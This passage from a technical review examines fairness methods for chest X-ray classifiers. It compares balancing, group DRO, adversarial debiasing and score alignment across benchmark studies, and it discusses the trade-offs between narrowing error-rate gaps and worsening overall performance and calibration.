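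The amount of group information detected also depends on the probe. After one method in the study, designed to erase information after training, linear probes performed close to chance, but nonlinear probes still reached 0.83 to 0.91. Yang and colleagues, who found that DANN kept its fairness best at other hospitals, measured leftover information only with logistic regression, a linear probe, so their figures are lower bounds on how much group information the features contain.

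Two other papers report similar results. In *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability* (2026), the adversary became less accurate during training, but a logistic regression trained afterwards still recovered considerable information about the protected attributes. The paper's explanation is the adversary's limited capacity and the correlation between the attributes and the target. *Vectors Are Not Neutral* (2026) studied language models that summarise clinical text. Adversarial training made gender harder to recover from the targeted representation, though not down to chance, and the protection was specific to that representation, so hiding the group in one layer of a network does not hide it in the others.

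How much this matters for patients depends on whether the group information reaches the score. In the edema networks of Parikh and colleagues, a probe restricted to patients with the same diagnosis recovered sex with an AUROC of 0.98 from the ordinary features, but only 0.61 from the ordinary scores. After within-diagnosis alignment with the normalising flow, the AUROC was 0.59 from the features and 0.51 from the scores. Equalised odds depends only on the scores, so a hospital that wants equal error rates should probe those. Removing group information from the features matters more if somebody else will later use them for a different task.

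## Does any method beat simple data balancing for the worst-off group?

In 2022, Zhang and colleagues tested all four families of methods on the same chest X-rays, and none did significantly better than balanced training for the worst-off group. In a later, larger benchmark of medical images, no method significantly beat even ordinary training. Papers from 2026 report better results for some of the same methods, but they mostly measure something other than how well the worst-off group does.

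### Ten ways to train the same network

Zhang and colleagues compared three baselines (ERM, balanced training and a separate model for each group) with two kinds of fairness method. Group DRO, JTT and ARL aim to improve performance for the worst-off group. MeanMatch, MMDMatch, a within-diagnosis adversary and FairALM aim for equalised odds. FairALM treats equal error rates as a constraint and increases the penalty for violating it as training goes on.

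The experiments used separate classifiers for "No Finding", pneumothorax and fracture on both MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert. Groups were defined by sex, race (White, Black or Other) or age (four bands), so each method was tested on 18 combinations of dataset, label and attribute. Every classifier was a DenseNet-121, a 121-layer network pretrained on everyday photographs. A sixth of the images formed the test set, and the rest were used for five-fold validation.

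They used the bootstrap to judge whether a difference was real. In each of 250 repetitions, they resampled the test set with replacement, drew at random from the five trained models, and recalculated the difference between each method and balanced training. The middle 95% of these differences forms an interval. A method is significantly better than balanced training only if the whole interval lies on the side of zero that indicates better performance.

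For "No Finding" in MIMIC-CXR, which the paper describes as representative of the other tasks, no method passed this test on any measure, including AUROC, cross-entropy, calibration error, and recall and specificity at a fixed threshold. Group DRO did not significantly improve results. JTT and ARL produced worse and more poorly calibrated models, which is consistent with the extra weight they give to rare or wrong labels. Balanced training sometimes beat ERM and the separate models, especially on AUROC.

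The stopping rule gave the baselines some help. Zhang and colleagues checked each model on validation data every 200 steps and stopped training once the worst group's AUROC had gone five checks without improving. They applied this rule to ERM too, so its stopping point suited the worst-off group even though ERM does not otherwise use group information. Five checks cover only about a quarter of a pass through the MIMIC-CXR training images, so the networks had little time to memorise their data. Memorisation made group DRO fail in the unregularised runs of Sagawa and colleagues, but it is an unlikely explanation for the method's failure here.

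The experimental design almost guaranteed that adversarial debiasing and the matching penalties would tie with simple data balancing. These methods all used balanced batches, so with a penalty weight of zero they are the same as balanced training. Choosing models by worst-group AUROC favoured small penalties, so the chosen models were already close to balanced training.

"Not significantly better" also does not mean "equal". How large a difference could go unnoticed depends mainly on how many positive images the worst-off group has in the test set. When negatives far outnumber positives, the standard error of an AUROC of $A$, estimated from $n_+$ positive images, is roughly

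$$A\,\sqrt{\frac{1-A}{(1+A)\,n_+}}$$

The table applies this to four groups, with an AUROC of 0.80 and the number of positives that the group sizes and prevalences imply.

| Label and group | Positive test images | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No Finding, over 80, MIMIC-CXR | 1,930 | ±0.012 |
| Pneumothorax, over 80, MIMIC-CXR | 250 | ±0.033 |
| Fracture, Black patients, MIMIC-CXR | 72 | ±0.062 |
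| Fracture, Black patients, CheXpert | 49 | ±0.075 |

The difference between two models' AUROCs is usually less uncertain than either AUROC alone, because both models tend to do poorly on the same images. Still, a method that raised the AUROC for fracture in Black patients by 0.02 could easily have gone undetected. An improvement of that size would probably have been detected for "No Finding", which is much more common. The negative result is therefore fairly strong for "No Finding" and weak for the rare labels.

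The abstract of a 2021 workshop version, *Improving the Fairness of Deep Chest X-ray Classifiers*, is more positive, reporting that certain methods gave limited improvements in worst-case performance for selected metrics and protected attributes. This and the 2022 result could both be true. The abstract does not name the baseline, and if it was ERM, balancing may have achieved the same gains.

### A larger benchmark, with ordinary training as the standard

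Zong, Yang and Hospedales (2022) asked the same question of medical images in general in *MEDFAIR*, a benchmark published in 2023. They trained more than 7,000 models to compare 11 algorithms on ten datasets, including CheXpert, MIMIC-CXR and sets of skin photographs, eye scans and brain MRI. The algorithms include ERM, balanced training, group DRO and three adversarial methods, but not JTT, ARL, MeanMatch or MMDMatch, so the results provide no evidence for or against JTT.

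Because a single dataset can favour a method by luck, Zong and colleagues compared average ranks. For each of 18 combinations of dataset and attribute, they ranked the algorithms by the AUROC of the worst-off group and by two other measures. They then applied the Friedman test, which checks whether the average ranks differ by more than chance would produce, and the Nemenyi test, which sets how far apart two averages must be to count as different. With $k = 11$ algorithms and $N = 18$ combinations, that distance is

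$$3.22\,\sqrt{\frac{k(k+1)}{6N}} = 3.22\,\sqrt{\frac{132}{108}} \approx 3.56$$

where 3.22 is the tabulated constant for 11 algorithms at the 5% level. On worst-group AUROC, ERM had an average rank of 5.12. To beat it significantly, an algorithm would have needed an average rank of 1.56 or better, which means coming first or second nearly every time. None did. Balanced training averaged 6.13 and group DRO 5.69, both slightly behind ERM.

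Stochastic weight averaging densely (SWAD) had the best average, 2.79. It averages the network's parameters over every step in one stretch of training, and uses the validation loss to decide where the stretch begins and ends. The averaged parameters tend to lie in a flat region of the loss surface, where small changes to them hardly affect the loss, and networks there often perform better on unfamiliar data. SWAD does not use patient groups during training.

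The next table gives worst-group AUROC for "No Finding" on the two chest X-ray collections. LAFTR, the highest-ranked of the adversarial methods, trains the network's features against an adversary.

| Data and groups | ERM | Balanced | Group DRO | LAFTR | SWAD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CheXpert, age | 0.784 | 0.612 | 0.799 | 0.835 | 0.845 |
| CheXpert, sex | 0.881 | 0.875 | 0.862 | 0.876 | 0.887 |
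| CheXpert, race | 0.878 | 0.877 | 0.860 | 0.880 | 0.887 |
| MIMIC-CXR, age | 0.811 | 0.710 | 0.786 | 0.811 | 0.822 |
| MIMIC-CXR, sex | 0.856 | 0.853 | 0.850 | 0.854 | 0.862 |
| MIMIC-CXR, race | 0.855 | 0.853 | 0.849 | 0.857 | 0.864 |

SWAD ranked first among the 11 algorithms in every row. It beat ERM in 14 of the 18 combinations, which would have been significant on a simple sign test (p = 0.03) if that one comparison had been planned in advance. That calculation is generous because several combinations share the same images and SWAD stands out only in hindsight. The Nemenyi test is strict because it allows for all 55 pairs of algorithms. If SWAD kept the same lead over ERM, it would reach significance on that test with about 42 combinations. The improvement looks real but mostly small, and the benchmark was too small to confirm it.

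Group DRO did worse than ERM in five of the six rows, by 0.006 to 0.024, and better only for age groups in CheXpert.

### Results from 2026

Most newer comparisons come from papers that propose a new method and use group DRO, JTT or adversarial training as baselines. Researchers want to show that their own method is better, so they have an incentive to tune it more carefully than the baselines.

Kurian, Caquilpan Parra and colleagues (2026), in *Worst-Group Equalized Odds Regularization for Multi-Attribute Fair Medical Image Classification*, trained DenseNet-121 networks to detect pleural effusion, cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart) and atelectasis (partial collapse of a lung) in 82,282 MIMIC-CXR images. They measured unfairness as

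$$1 - \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\min_g \text{TPR}_g}{\max_g \text{TPR}_g} + \frac{\min_g \text{FPR}_g}{\max_g \text{FPR}_g}\right)$$

and averaged it over age, race and sex. The formula uses ratios, so false-positive rates of 2% and 4% add as much to the gap as rates of 20% and 40%. Sun, Li and Sun (2026), in *Representation Disentanglement for Fair Chest X-ray Diagnosis*, worked with CheXpert and four labels, including "No Finding" and pneumothorax. They divided 34,809 test images into eight groups by age, sex and ethnicity together, and report the equalised-odds gap in per cent. The two gap columns below are on different scales.

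| Training | Gap, Kurian and colleagues | AUROC change | Gap, Sun and colleagues | AUROC change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 0.254 | – | 15.4 | – |
| Resampling | – | – | 14.3 | −0.007 |
| Group DRO | 0.163 | −0.008 | 12.4 | −0.017 |
| JTT | 0.156 | −0.015 | – | – |
| Adversarial | 0.154 | −0.010 | 15.7 | −0.020 |
| The paper's own method | 0.127 | −0.007 | 10.9 | −0.004 |

In the MIMIC-CXR experiment, the three older methods all cut the gap by more than a third. Their standard errors are about 0.05, too large to distinguish the methods from one another. They also did better than FairBatch (0.195), which adapts the mix of groups in each batch and is the closest to balanced training in that comparison. This is the best recent evidence for the older methods, but it concerns gaps. Neither paper reports the AUROC of the worst-off group, and average AUROC fell for every method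 in both papers.

Sun and colleagues report that Group DRO narrowed the AUROC gap between the best and worst groups by 0.005, but average AUROC fell by 0.017, so the worst-off group's AUROC probably fell too. Their adversarial method, DANN, left the equalised-odds gap slightly larger than ordinary training did. It also removed little information about sex from the model's features. A classifier trained on those features identified the patient's sex correctly 86.0% of the time, compared with 86.2% with features from ordinary training.

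Kurian and colleagues also kept only patients with at least one of the three conditions, so every patient without effusion had an enlarged heart, a partly collapsed lung or both. This makes the task harder, which may explain why ordinary training reached an AUROC of only 0.749. It also excludes the healthy patients on whom the "No Finding" studies depend. The paper describes tuning the weights of its own penalty but doesn't describe any tuning of the baselines.

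*Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) measured worst-group accuracy on CheXpert and found very large differences. These are the results, in per cent, with no group labels in training or validation.

| Training | Worst-group accuracy | Average accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ERM | 41.7 | 88.6 |
| JTT | 60.4 | 75.2 |
| Last layer retrained with balanced classes | 74.6 | 79.3 |
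| MARLA, the paper's own method | 75.3 | 79.6 |

JTT raised worst-group accuracy by almost 19 points, but refitting only the last layer of the ERM network, with equal numbers of healthy and ill patients, raised it by 33. The likely reason is the classification threshold. Only about 10% of CheXpert images have no finding, so if the task is to detect any pathology, an ordinary network can reach high average accuracy by labelling almost everyone ill. Its accuracy on healthy patients is then poor in every group. Any method that gives the rarer label more weight will shift the scores and correct this, and so would changing the original network's threshold. These shifts don't change AUROC, which is one reason why a method can do very well on worst-group accuracy and show no gain in Zhang and colleagues' 2022 comparison.

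Gourabathina and colleagues tested group DRO on CheXpert only when the training and validation data identified groups by race alone or by gender alone. Group DRO reached about 70%, with a standard deviation of 7.5 points over three runs, and class-balanced retraining reached 71% under the same conditions. Their own method beat class balancing by 0.7 points in the table above and by about 2 points in this test, so simple balancing came close even in a paper proposing a new method.

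*Stride-Net* (Rashid, Imam and colleagues, 2026) compares its method with group DRO, JTT, ARL, FairALM, MMDMatch and adversarial training on "No Finding". It plots the results without printing the numbers, and describes the older methods' gains as modest and often accompanied by lower accuracy. Its main table instead uses two baselines, attributed to *CheXclusion* and the underdiagnosis study, which it describes as methods for reducing bias. Both of those studies set out to measure bias in ordinary networks, not to reduce it, so it is hard to know what the table compares. The table therefore adds little to the case for or against any of the methods.

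### Why balancing is hard to beat, and where it fails

Balanced training and group DRO both work by changing how much each group counts. Suppose that an image reveals the patient's group, as chest X-rays largely do for age and sex. All the images that look like a given image $x$ then come from one group and carry the same weight $w_g$. Among them, the weighted share of positives is

$$\frac{w_g\,P(Y=1,\,x)}{w_g\,P(Y=1,\,x) + w_g\,P(Y=0,\,x)} = P(Y=1 \mid x)$$

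If the groups depend only on the attribute, the group weight cancels, and the best possible score for every image is the same under ERM, balanced training and group DRO. The weights can make a difference only because real networks have limited data and training time, and learn less about groups that are rare in the data. Balancing already corrects most of this problem. Group DRO can improve on balancing only by finding better weights than equal ones, and it searches for them using group losses that also reflect prevalence and label errors. With hundreds of thousands of images, the remaining gain is probably small.

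JTT's weights do not cancel, because they depend on the label as well as the image.

Balancing also has a cost, which grows quickly as the smallest group shrinks. Showing the same few images again and again adds no new information about that group, while the larger groups lose influence. A rough measure is the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted images that would give an average of the same precision. If group $g$ makes up a share $p_g$ of the data, balancing $K$ groups keeps this fraction of the original sample:

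$$\frac{n_{\text{eff}}}{n} = \frac{K^2}{\sum_{g} 1/p_g}$$

For CheXpert, the fraction depends heavily on how researchers define the groups.

| Groups | Smallest group | Extra frequency of its images | Effective sample |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sex | 40.7% | 1.2 times | 97% |
| Age, four bands (Zhang and colleagues) | 13.9% | 1.8 times | 83% |
| Race, three categories | 5.4% | 6 times | 39% |
| Age, five bands (Zong and colleagues) | 0.8% | 25 times | 17% |

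The last row may help explain the strangest result in MEDFAIR, where worst-group AUROC fell from 0.784 to 0.612 when Zong and colleagues balanced CheXpert by age. One of their age groups is patients under 20, who supply only about 1,400 training images. Balancing shows the network those images 25 times as often, which makes it more likely to memorise them. Zhang and colleagues had no such group, and their age balancing changed the training data only slightly.

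Memorisation can't fully explain the drop, though. Three other algorithms scored between 0.546 and 0.594 in the same row, and two of them do not resample. The remaining seven scored between 0.784 and 0.845. This gap suggests that the runs differed in something besides the training method. The under-20 group also has only about 180 test images, of which roughly 38 have no finding. The drop is a good reason not to balance very small groups without checking the result, but its exact size is unreliable.

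Balancing by group also corrects only one kind of imbalance. *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes three that often occur together: some groups are rare, some labels are rare, or an attribute predicts the label in training but not in later use. Across more than 10,000 models trained with 20 algorithms on 12 datasets, it found that existing algorithms help with some of these problems but not others. It classifies MIMIC-CXR as having only rare groups, and CheXpert as having rare groups and a rare label. A third chest X-ray dataset, CXRMultisite, has all three problems.

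Balancing every combination of attribute and label would address more of this, but some of those groups are very small. In the version of CheXpert that *Change is Hard* uses, the smallest of the 12 combinations has 506 of the 167,093 training images. Weighting the combinations equally would show the model each of those 506 images about 28 times as often.

*Hybrid Vision Transformer_GAN Attribute Neutralizer for Mitigating Bias in Chest X_Ray Diagnosis* (2026) compares six strategies on the NIH collection, including balanced sampling and networks that edit the image to hide the patient's age or sex. Balanced sampling had a worst-group AUROC similar to that of the unmodified classifier. The spread in AUROC between groups did not differ significantly across the six strategies (p = 0.32).

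Rare diseases remain a problem for group DRO as well. *Who Gets Missed in the Tail?* (2026) follows rare findings in MIMIC-CXR and VinDr-CXR, from how a model ranks the images to which ones it flags at a threshold. Neither group DRO nor training methods designed for rare labels fully determined which patients with a rare finding scored below the threshold and were missed.

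## Do smaller gaps come from helping some patients or from doing worse for all?

Aligning two groups overall, so that a classifier's scores look the same in both, forces it to make errors whenever the condition is more common in one group than in the other. Parikh and colleagues give the limit. Let $e_g$ be the share of patients in group $g$ whom the classifier labels wrongly, and $\pi_g$ the prevalence in that group. If the classifier labels the same share of both groups positive, then

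$$e_a + e_b \ \ge\ |\pi_a - \pi_b|$$

In any group $g$, false positives raise the share of positive predictions relative to the prevalence and false negatives lower it, so the share and the prevalence differ by at most the error rate $e_g$. If both groups have the same share $p$ of positive predictions, then $p$ is within $e_a$ of $\pi_a$ and within $e_b$ of $\pi_b$, so the two prevalences differ by at most $e_a + e_b$.

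In MIMIC-CXR, "No Finding" applies to 63.41% of images from patients aged 18 to 40 and 22.86% of images from those over 80. An overall-aligned classifier's error rates for these two age groups must therefore add up to at least 40.6 percentage points. The label applies to 42.62% of images from women and 37.09% of images from men, so the minimum for the two sexes is 5.5 points. For pneumothorax, prevalence differs by less than one point between the youngest and oldest groups, so the minimum is negligible.

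The inequality does not determine which age group the classifier gets wrong. A classifier that was right about every young patient would have to call 63.41% of the over-80s healthy, so it would miss more than half of those who are ill and put them at the back of the queue. A classifier that was right about every patient over 80 would have to call 64% of the healthy young patients ill and move them to the front.

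Real classifiers already make errors, and alignment adds to them. In an invented example, a classifier correctly labels 77% of healthy patients and 77% of ill patients, both among those under 40 and among those over 80. It labels 57% of the younger group and 35% of the older group healthy, and the two groups' error rates sum to 46 points, already above the limit. Suppose its scores follow normal curves and training shifts them until it labels 46% of each group healthy. The error rates then sum to 57 points. Before alignment, the classifier missed 23% of ill patients in both groups. Afterward, it misses 34% of ill patients over 80 and 14% of those under 40, an underdiagnosis gap of 20 points.

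### Aligning within each diagnosis

Within-diagnosis alignment has no such limit, because a perfect classifier satisfies it. Such a classifier gives every healthy patient one score and every ill patient another, regardless of group, and the share of patients it labels healthy can differ between groups when prevalence does.

Overall alignment can lower AUROC much more than within-outcome alignment. In the Dutch census data that Parikh and colleagues used, 20% of women and 62% of men had high-level occupations, a gap close to the one for age in MIMIC-CXR. Overall alignment by sex lowered AUROC from 0.90 to 0.71, while within-outcome alignment lowered it only to 0.89.

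Aligning scores across groups within each diagnosis worsens calibration, because calibration conflicts with equalised odds when prevalence differs between groups. Suppose an aligned "No Finding" score is three times as common among healthy patients as among ill ones. By Bayes' theorem, the odds of being healthy at that score are three times the group's overall odds, which are 1.73 for patients aged 18 to 40 and 0.30 for those over 80. The same score therefore means an 84% chance of being healthy for a young patient and a 47% chance for an old one, so no single risk estimate can be correct for both.

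Clinical guidelines often set a risk threshold based on the benefits and harms of treatment. Zhang and colleagues warn that decisions based on scores like these are unlikely to follow such guidelines.

Within-diagnosis alignment has the advantage that a later change in prevalence alone leaves the groups' error rates equal, because it compares only patients with the same diagnosis. Overall alignment lacks this advantage. Parikh and colleagues trained models on data with equal prevalence, then tested them as the groups' prevalences moved apart. With overall alignment, the gap in positive predictions grew from 0.02 to 0.19. With within-diagnosis alignment, the equalised-odds gap hardly changed, going from 0.05 to 0.03.

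### A proof that removing group information has a cost

Prevalence is only one reason why an image might carry useful information about the patient's group. *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks* (Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024) gives a more general proof, which covers overall alignment of a network's features when the test data come from the same population as the training data.

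They divide what an image $X$ shows into disease features $X_D$, which the disease causes, and group features $X_G$, which the patient's group causes. They call data biased if the group features help predict the label even when the disease features are known. Write $Z_0$ for the features that ordinary training produces and $Z_1$ for those that remain after removal. The argument rests on two premises and two definitions:

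1. Ordinary training keeps exactly the parts of the image that help predict the label, and ignores the rest.
2. Features that are independent of the group can depend only on $X_D$.
3. Removal is effective if $Z_0$ contained group information in the training data and $Z_1$ contains none, so that $I(Z_0; G) > I(Z_1; G) = 0$.
4. Removal is harmless if, in the test data, $Z_1$ is as informative about the label as the whole image, so that $I(Z_1; Y) = I(X; Y)$.

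If removal is effective, then ordinary training kept some group information, so by the first premise that information helped predict the label, and the training data are biased.

Now suppose that removal is harmless. The information in the image splits into two parts:

$$I(X; Y) = I(X_D; Y) + I(X_G; Y \mid X_D)$$

The second premise limits $Z_1$ to the first part at most. $Z_1$ can match the whole image only if the second part is zero, meaning the test data are unbiased. The same data cannot be both biased and unbiased, so removal can be both effective and harmless only if the training and test data differ.

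Both premises are open to question. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that the first describes an ideal network with unlimited data. A network trained on too few images might learn useless group information, and removing it could even help, though they doubt that this matters for large modern networks. The edema networks that Parikh and colleagues trained suggest that it might matter. Their features revealed the patient's sex far better than their scores did, so much of the group information in the features seems to contribute very little to the diagnosis.

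The second premise also looks too strong. Suppose hearts look larger in one sex by the same amount in sick and healthy patients. A network could subtract the typical heart size for the patient's sex from the measured size. The result might have the same distribution in both sexes, yet the network needs the group features to compute it. If the disease were equally common in both sexes, this subtraction could remove the group information without losing anything.

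When prevalence differs between groups, though, the conclusion holds without either premise. If $Z_1$ is as informative as the whole image, then $P(Y=1 \mid Z_1) = P(Y=1 \mid X)$ for every patient, so the two sides also have equal averages within each group. The left-hand average is the same for every group because $Z_1$ is independent of the group. The right-hand average is the group's prevalence, provided that the image reveals the patient's group. The prevalences would therefore have to be equal.

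Chest X-rays come close to meeting that condition. Jones and Glocker (2025), in *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases*, trained networks to recognise the groups from the images. On CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR, AUROC was 0.92 to 0.93 for age (under or over 60), 0.94 to 0.95 for race (White or not) and 0.98 to 0.99 for sex. Removing all age information must therefore lower performance on "No Finding", but the theorem does not quantify the loss.

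### When the bias will not be there later

Removal makes more sense if the training data contain a pattern that will be absent when doctors use the classifier. Jones and colleagues tested this on 11 combinations of dataset and attribute from five collections of medical images, including CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR. Across 660 runs, they compared ordinary training with an adversarial method, including a within-diagnosis version of the adversary.

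They treated the original data as unbiased and damaged one group's training images in three ways:

- They blurred half of the group's positive images, so that the disease looked different in that group.
- They deleted half of its positive images, so that the disease looked rarer.
- They labelled half of its positive images negative.

When training and testing both used the original data, the adversary lowered accuracy or left it about the same for both groups in all 11 combinations, as the theorem predicts. When training used damaged data and testing used the original, the adversary helped the damaged group in one situation, when the images were blurred and the groups were easy to tell apart. It gave little benefit when positives were missing or mislabelled. Where the groups were hard to tell apart, it made performance considerably worse for both, perhaps because the network could not discard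 the faint signs of the group without also discarding signs of disease. The within-diagnosis adversary showed the same trends, although the theorem does not cover it.

The six chest X-ray combinations had the groups that were easiest to tell apart, so these are relatively favourable conditions for removal. But blurring only crudely imitates a real difference in how disease looks, and the original data were not free of bias in the theorem's sense, since prevalence in MIMIC-CXR varies considerably with age. The experiments also used the same settings for every dataset. Jones and colleagues accepted only settings at which the adversary did about as badly as guessing from group sizes, which excludes the light penalties that other studies include.

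Someone also has to decide which patterns a classifier should not rely on. Jones and Glocker argue that every method for reducing or measuring bias assumes an answer. One of their examples is a disease that is more common in one racial group because its members have had worse access to healthcare. A classifier that uses race to predict this disease may be accurate today and still rely on an inequality that a hospital wants to end. By contrast, older people have more abnormal X-rays, and no hospital expects that to change. No one can tell from the data alone which case applies. Yang and colleagues likewise say that a classifier should not ignore an attribute that contributes to the disease, and that the people who deploy it should make this decision.

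### What happened when researchers closed the gaps

Zhang and colleagues ran the most direct test of which patients gain or lose. They trained "No Finding" classifiers on MIMIC-CXR with the score-reading adversary, MeanMatch and MMDMatch, increased the penalty weight λ in steps up to 100, and recorded results separately for each racial group.

When the weight λ was large, the differences between groups in recall, specificity and average score went to zero, as intended. But AUROC dropped sharply, and cross-entropy and calibration error rose. No group did better than with balanced training at any weight, except that recall sometimes rose while specificity fell by a corresponding amount. The small weights that did best in the main comparison did not close the gaps.

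A method that penalises differences can always reduce them through this kind of collapse. A classifier that gives every patient the same score satisfies equalised odds perfectly, but its AUROC is 0.5. The choice of threshold can have a milder version of this effect. On census income data, Parikh and colleagues found that an overall-aligned model had an equalised-odds gap of 0.40 at a threshold chosen on validation data and 0.06 at a threshold of 0.5. At 0.5, the higher of the two, the model predicted a high income for very few people of either sex, which left little room for a difference.

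Their chest X-ray results are much more encouraging. The main ones come from applying normalising flows to networks that detect edema and cardiomegaly on CheXpert. After half of women's positive images were removed from the training and test data, edema appeared on 20.5% of women's test images and 30.9% of men's. The table gives the edema results averaged over three runs. The last column is the difference between the sexes in how far the average score was from the observed frequency.

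| Training | AUROC | Equalised-odds gap | Calibration difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ERM | 0.839 | 0.102 | 0.013 |
| Overall alignment, strength 0.05 | 0.835 | 0.088 | 0.018 |
| Overall alignment, strength 0.50 | 0.835 | 0.019 | 0.062 |
| Overall alignment, strength 0.95 | 0.830 | 0.048 | 0.101 |
| Within diagnosis, strength 0.05 | 0.829 | 0.094 | 0.020 |
| Within diagnosis, strength 0.50 | 0.837 | 0.042 | 0.046 |
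| Within diagnosis, strength 0.95 | 0.834 | 0.016 | 0.072 |

The strongest within-diagnosis alignment cut the equalised-odds gap by more than four-fifths and lowered AUROC by 0.005, about as much as it varied between runs. For cardiomegaly, the gap fell from 0.092 to 0.014 and AUROC from 0.848 to 0.844. The calibration difference grew more than fivefold for edema and fourfold for cardiomegaly.

Overall alignment did well at medium strength and then got worse, probably because increasing the strength moved it past equalised odds and towards labelling equal shares of men and women positive. With these prevalences, a classifier of this quality that satisfied equalised odds would label about 5 percentage points more of the men positive than of the women. The difference was 15 points for the ordinary network, 7 points for overall alignment at medium strength, and 1 point at full strength, which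 is smaller than equalised odds requires.

The calibration errors suggest how the gap closed. After the strongest within-diagnosis alignment, the average predicted risk of edema was 5.0 points too high for women and 2.3 points too low for men. The ordinary network had been almost exactly right for women and 1.3 points too low for men. At a shared threshold, higher scores for women mean that the classifier catches more of their edema but raises more false alarms, while lower scores for men have the opposite effect. So a gap can close because errors shift between the groups and between missed cases and false alarms, even if the network reads neither group's images any better or worse.

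Yang and colleagues found similar trade-offs in a much larger study. They trained 3,456 models on MIMIC-CXR to predict "No Finding", effusion, pneumothorax or cardiomegaly, with groups defined by age, race, sex, or sex and race together. The six training methods were ERM, resampling, group DRO, DANN, a within-diagnosis version of DANN, and a moving average of the network's parameters. The trade-offs appeared on held-out images from the hospital that supplied the training data. On images from elsewhere, small gaps often did not persist.

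With ordinary training, the false-negative rate for cardiomegaly differed by 20 points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those over 80. Some group DRO and DANN models closed that gap at a similar AUROC. Resampling narrowed gaps in some cases. The pattern held for other conditions and attributes, and when the worst-off group's AUROC was used instead of the overall AUROC. It also held in networks that predicted 14 labels at once, although group DRO and resampling were not tested there.

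The other measures were less favourable. Besides the wider differences in calibration, "No Finding" models with smaller gaps in error rates had lower average precision and F1 scores, and effusion showed the same trend. (Average precision summarises precision over all thresholds.)

Closing a gap can reduce precision without changing AUROC. Suppose a hypothetical cardiomegaly classifier has an AUROC of 0.85 in both the youngest and oldest groups, with normally distributed scores, but at the shared threshold it detects 80% of cases in the oldest group and 60% in the youngest. Adding a constant to every score in the youngest group can raise its detection rate to 80%. AUROC within each group stays at 0.85, but the false-positive rate in the youngest group rises from 11% to 27%. If 5% of these patients have the condition, the change finds 10 more cases per 1,000 patients and adds about 146 false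 alarms. Precision in this group falls from 22% to 14%, and F1 falls from 0.32 to 0.23.

Whether that is an improvement depends on how harmful a missed case is compared with a false alarm. It would look like a complete success if judged by the false-negative gap that Yang and colleagues plotted.

### How far the results disagree

Zhang and colleagues concluded that the methods equalize performance by making it worse for every group, while Yang and colleagues concluded that some methods close gaps with little loss of performance. Haoran Zhang and Marzyeh Ghassemi worked on both papers, and both studies used DenseNet-121 networks and MIMIC-CXR. Much of the difference between the conclusions comes from what the studies measured.

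| | Zhang and colleagues, λ sweep | Parikh and colleagues | Yang and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Groups | Three racial groups | Men and women | Two groups at a time, such as youngest and oldest |
| Gap | Recall, specificity and average scores | True-positive and false-positive rates | One error rate |
| Threshold | Fixed, the same for all groups | Shared; largest true-positive minus false-positive rate on validation data | Best F1, chosen again for each dataset, label, method and attribute |
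| Models shown | Every penalty weight | Every alignment strength | All trained models, with the best trade-offs marked |
| AUROC when the gap is small | Much lower | About 0.005 lower | Similar |

Matching one error rate between two groups is the easiest of these tasks because shifting one group's scores is enough, as in the cardiomegaly example, and the middle age groups don't count. Matching both error rates is harder, and matching them in three groups is harder still. Yang and colleagues also checked the opposite kind of error and found that gaps in missed disease and gaps in false alarms usually rise and fall together, though the relationship was more complicated for some combinations of label and attribute.

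How the models are picked also matters. There are 216 models for each combination of label and attribute, 36 from each method. A line through the best of them shows what was possible in that batch of runs, not what a hospital would get if it chose one setting and trained once. Some models will be on the line partly by luck. Zhang and colleagues instead followed each method as λ increased, including weights nobody would choose in practice.

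These differences do not explain everything. Parikh and colleagues reported both error rates at several strengths without picking the best models, and AUROC still barely moved. So equalised odds does not always require the sharp drop seen in the λ sweep. Whether it requires any drop depends on how well the network can classify each group's images. If the scores have the same distribution in every group within each diagnosis, AUROC must also be the same in every group. If one group's images are harder to classify and better training can't fix this, matching the distributions means lowering the other groups' AUROC to that group's level. If all groups start with about the same AUROC, shifting and stretching the scores may be enough.

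By this reasoning, equality by age should require a large drop in performance for "No Finding", since AUROC is worst for the oldest patients. Equality between Black and White patients should require only a small drop, because the ordinary network's AUROC did not differ significantly between them. Yet the λ sweep used racial groups, and the drop was large. This is probably because, with a large enough λ, the penalty outweighs the diagnostic loss, and the network can reduce the penalty most easily by making all its scores alike. A method that changed the scores less might have reached the same equality with a smaller drop, but nobody has compared the two kinds of method on the same groups and labels.

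Despite their disagreement, all three studies found that calibration got worse as error rates became more equal, and none reports that closing a gap raised any group's AUROC. The methods seem able to redistribute errors with a modest loss of performance, or to equalise them with a large one, but these experiments give no sign that they make a network better at classifying the disadvantaged group's X-rays.

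### Is a smaller gap worth a loss?

Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell make the best-known case against levelling down in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023). They observe that many fairness measures cause it, sometimes by making every group worse off, and they trace this to how researchers measure fairness. If researchers measure only how performance is distributed between groups, a method can correct only that distribution. They call the result "strict egalitarianism by default", because nobody has argued for equality regardless of the consequences. It also defeats the purpose of the field, which is presumably to help groups that have been treated badly.

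They object that researchers do not measure or report what would be needed to justify levelling down, though they do not rule it out entirely. They propose judging methods by the harms that people suffer. For a chest X-ray classifier, that would mean counting missed illnesses and false alarms in each group before and after applying the method. A plot of the gap against overall AUROC does not show these counts.

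Zhang and colleagues add a practical argument for the minimax criterion. Someone with a classifier that does as well as possible for the worst-off group can equalize it later by degrading its performance for the other groups. Turning an equal classifier into a minimax one is much harder, because knowing that groups perform equally doesn't show how to improve performance for any of them. They also warn that some gaps may reflect real differences in how hard the X-rays are to read, as when older patients have additional illnesses. They recommend a model in which no group could do better without another doing worse, and the models at large λ clearly don't meet that standard. Yang and colleagues are less prescriptive. They accept that enforcing equality can leave all groups worse off, and they publish the trade-off curves so that hospitals can choose for themselves.

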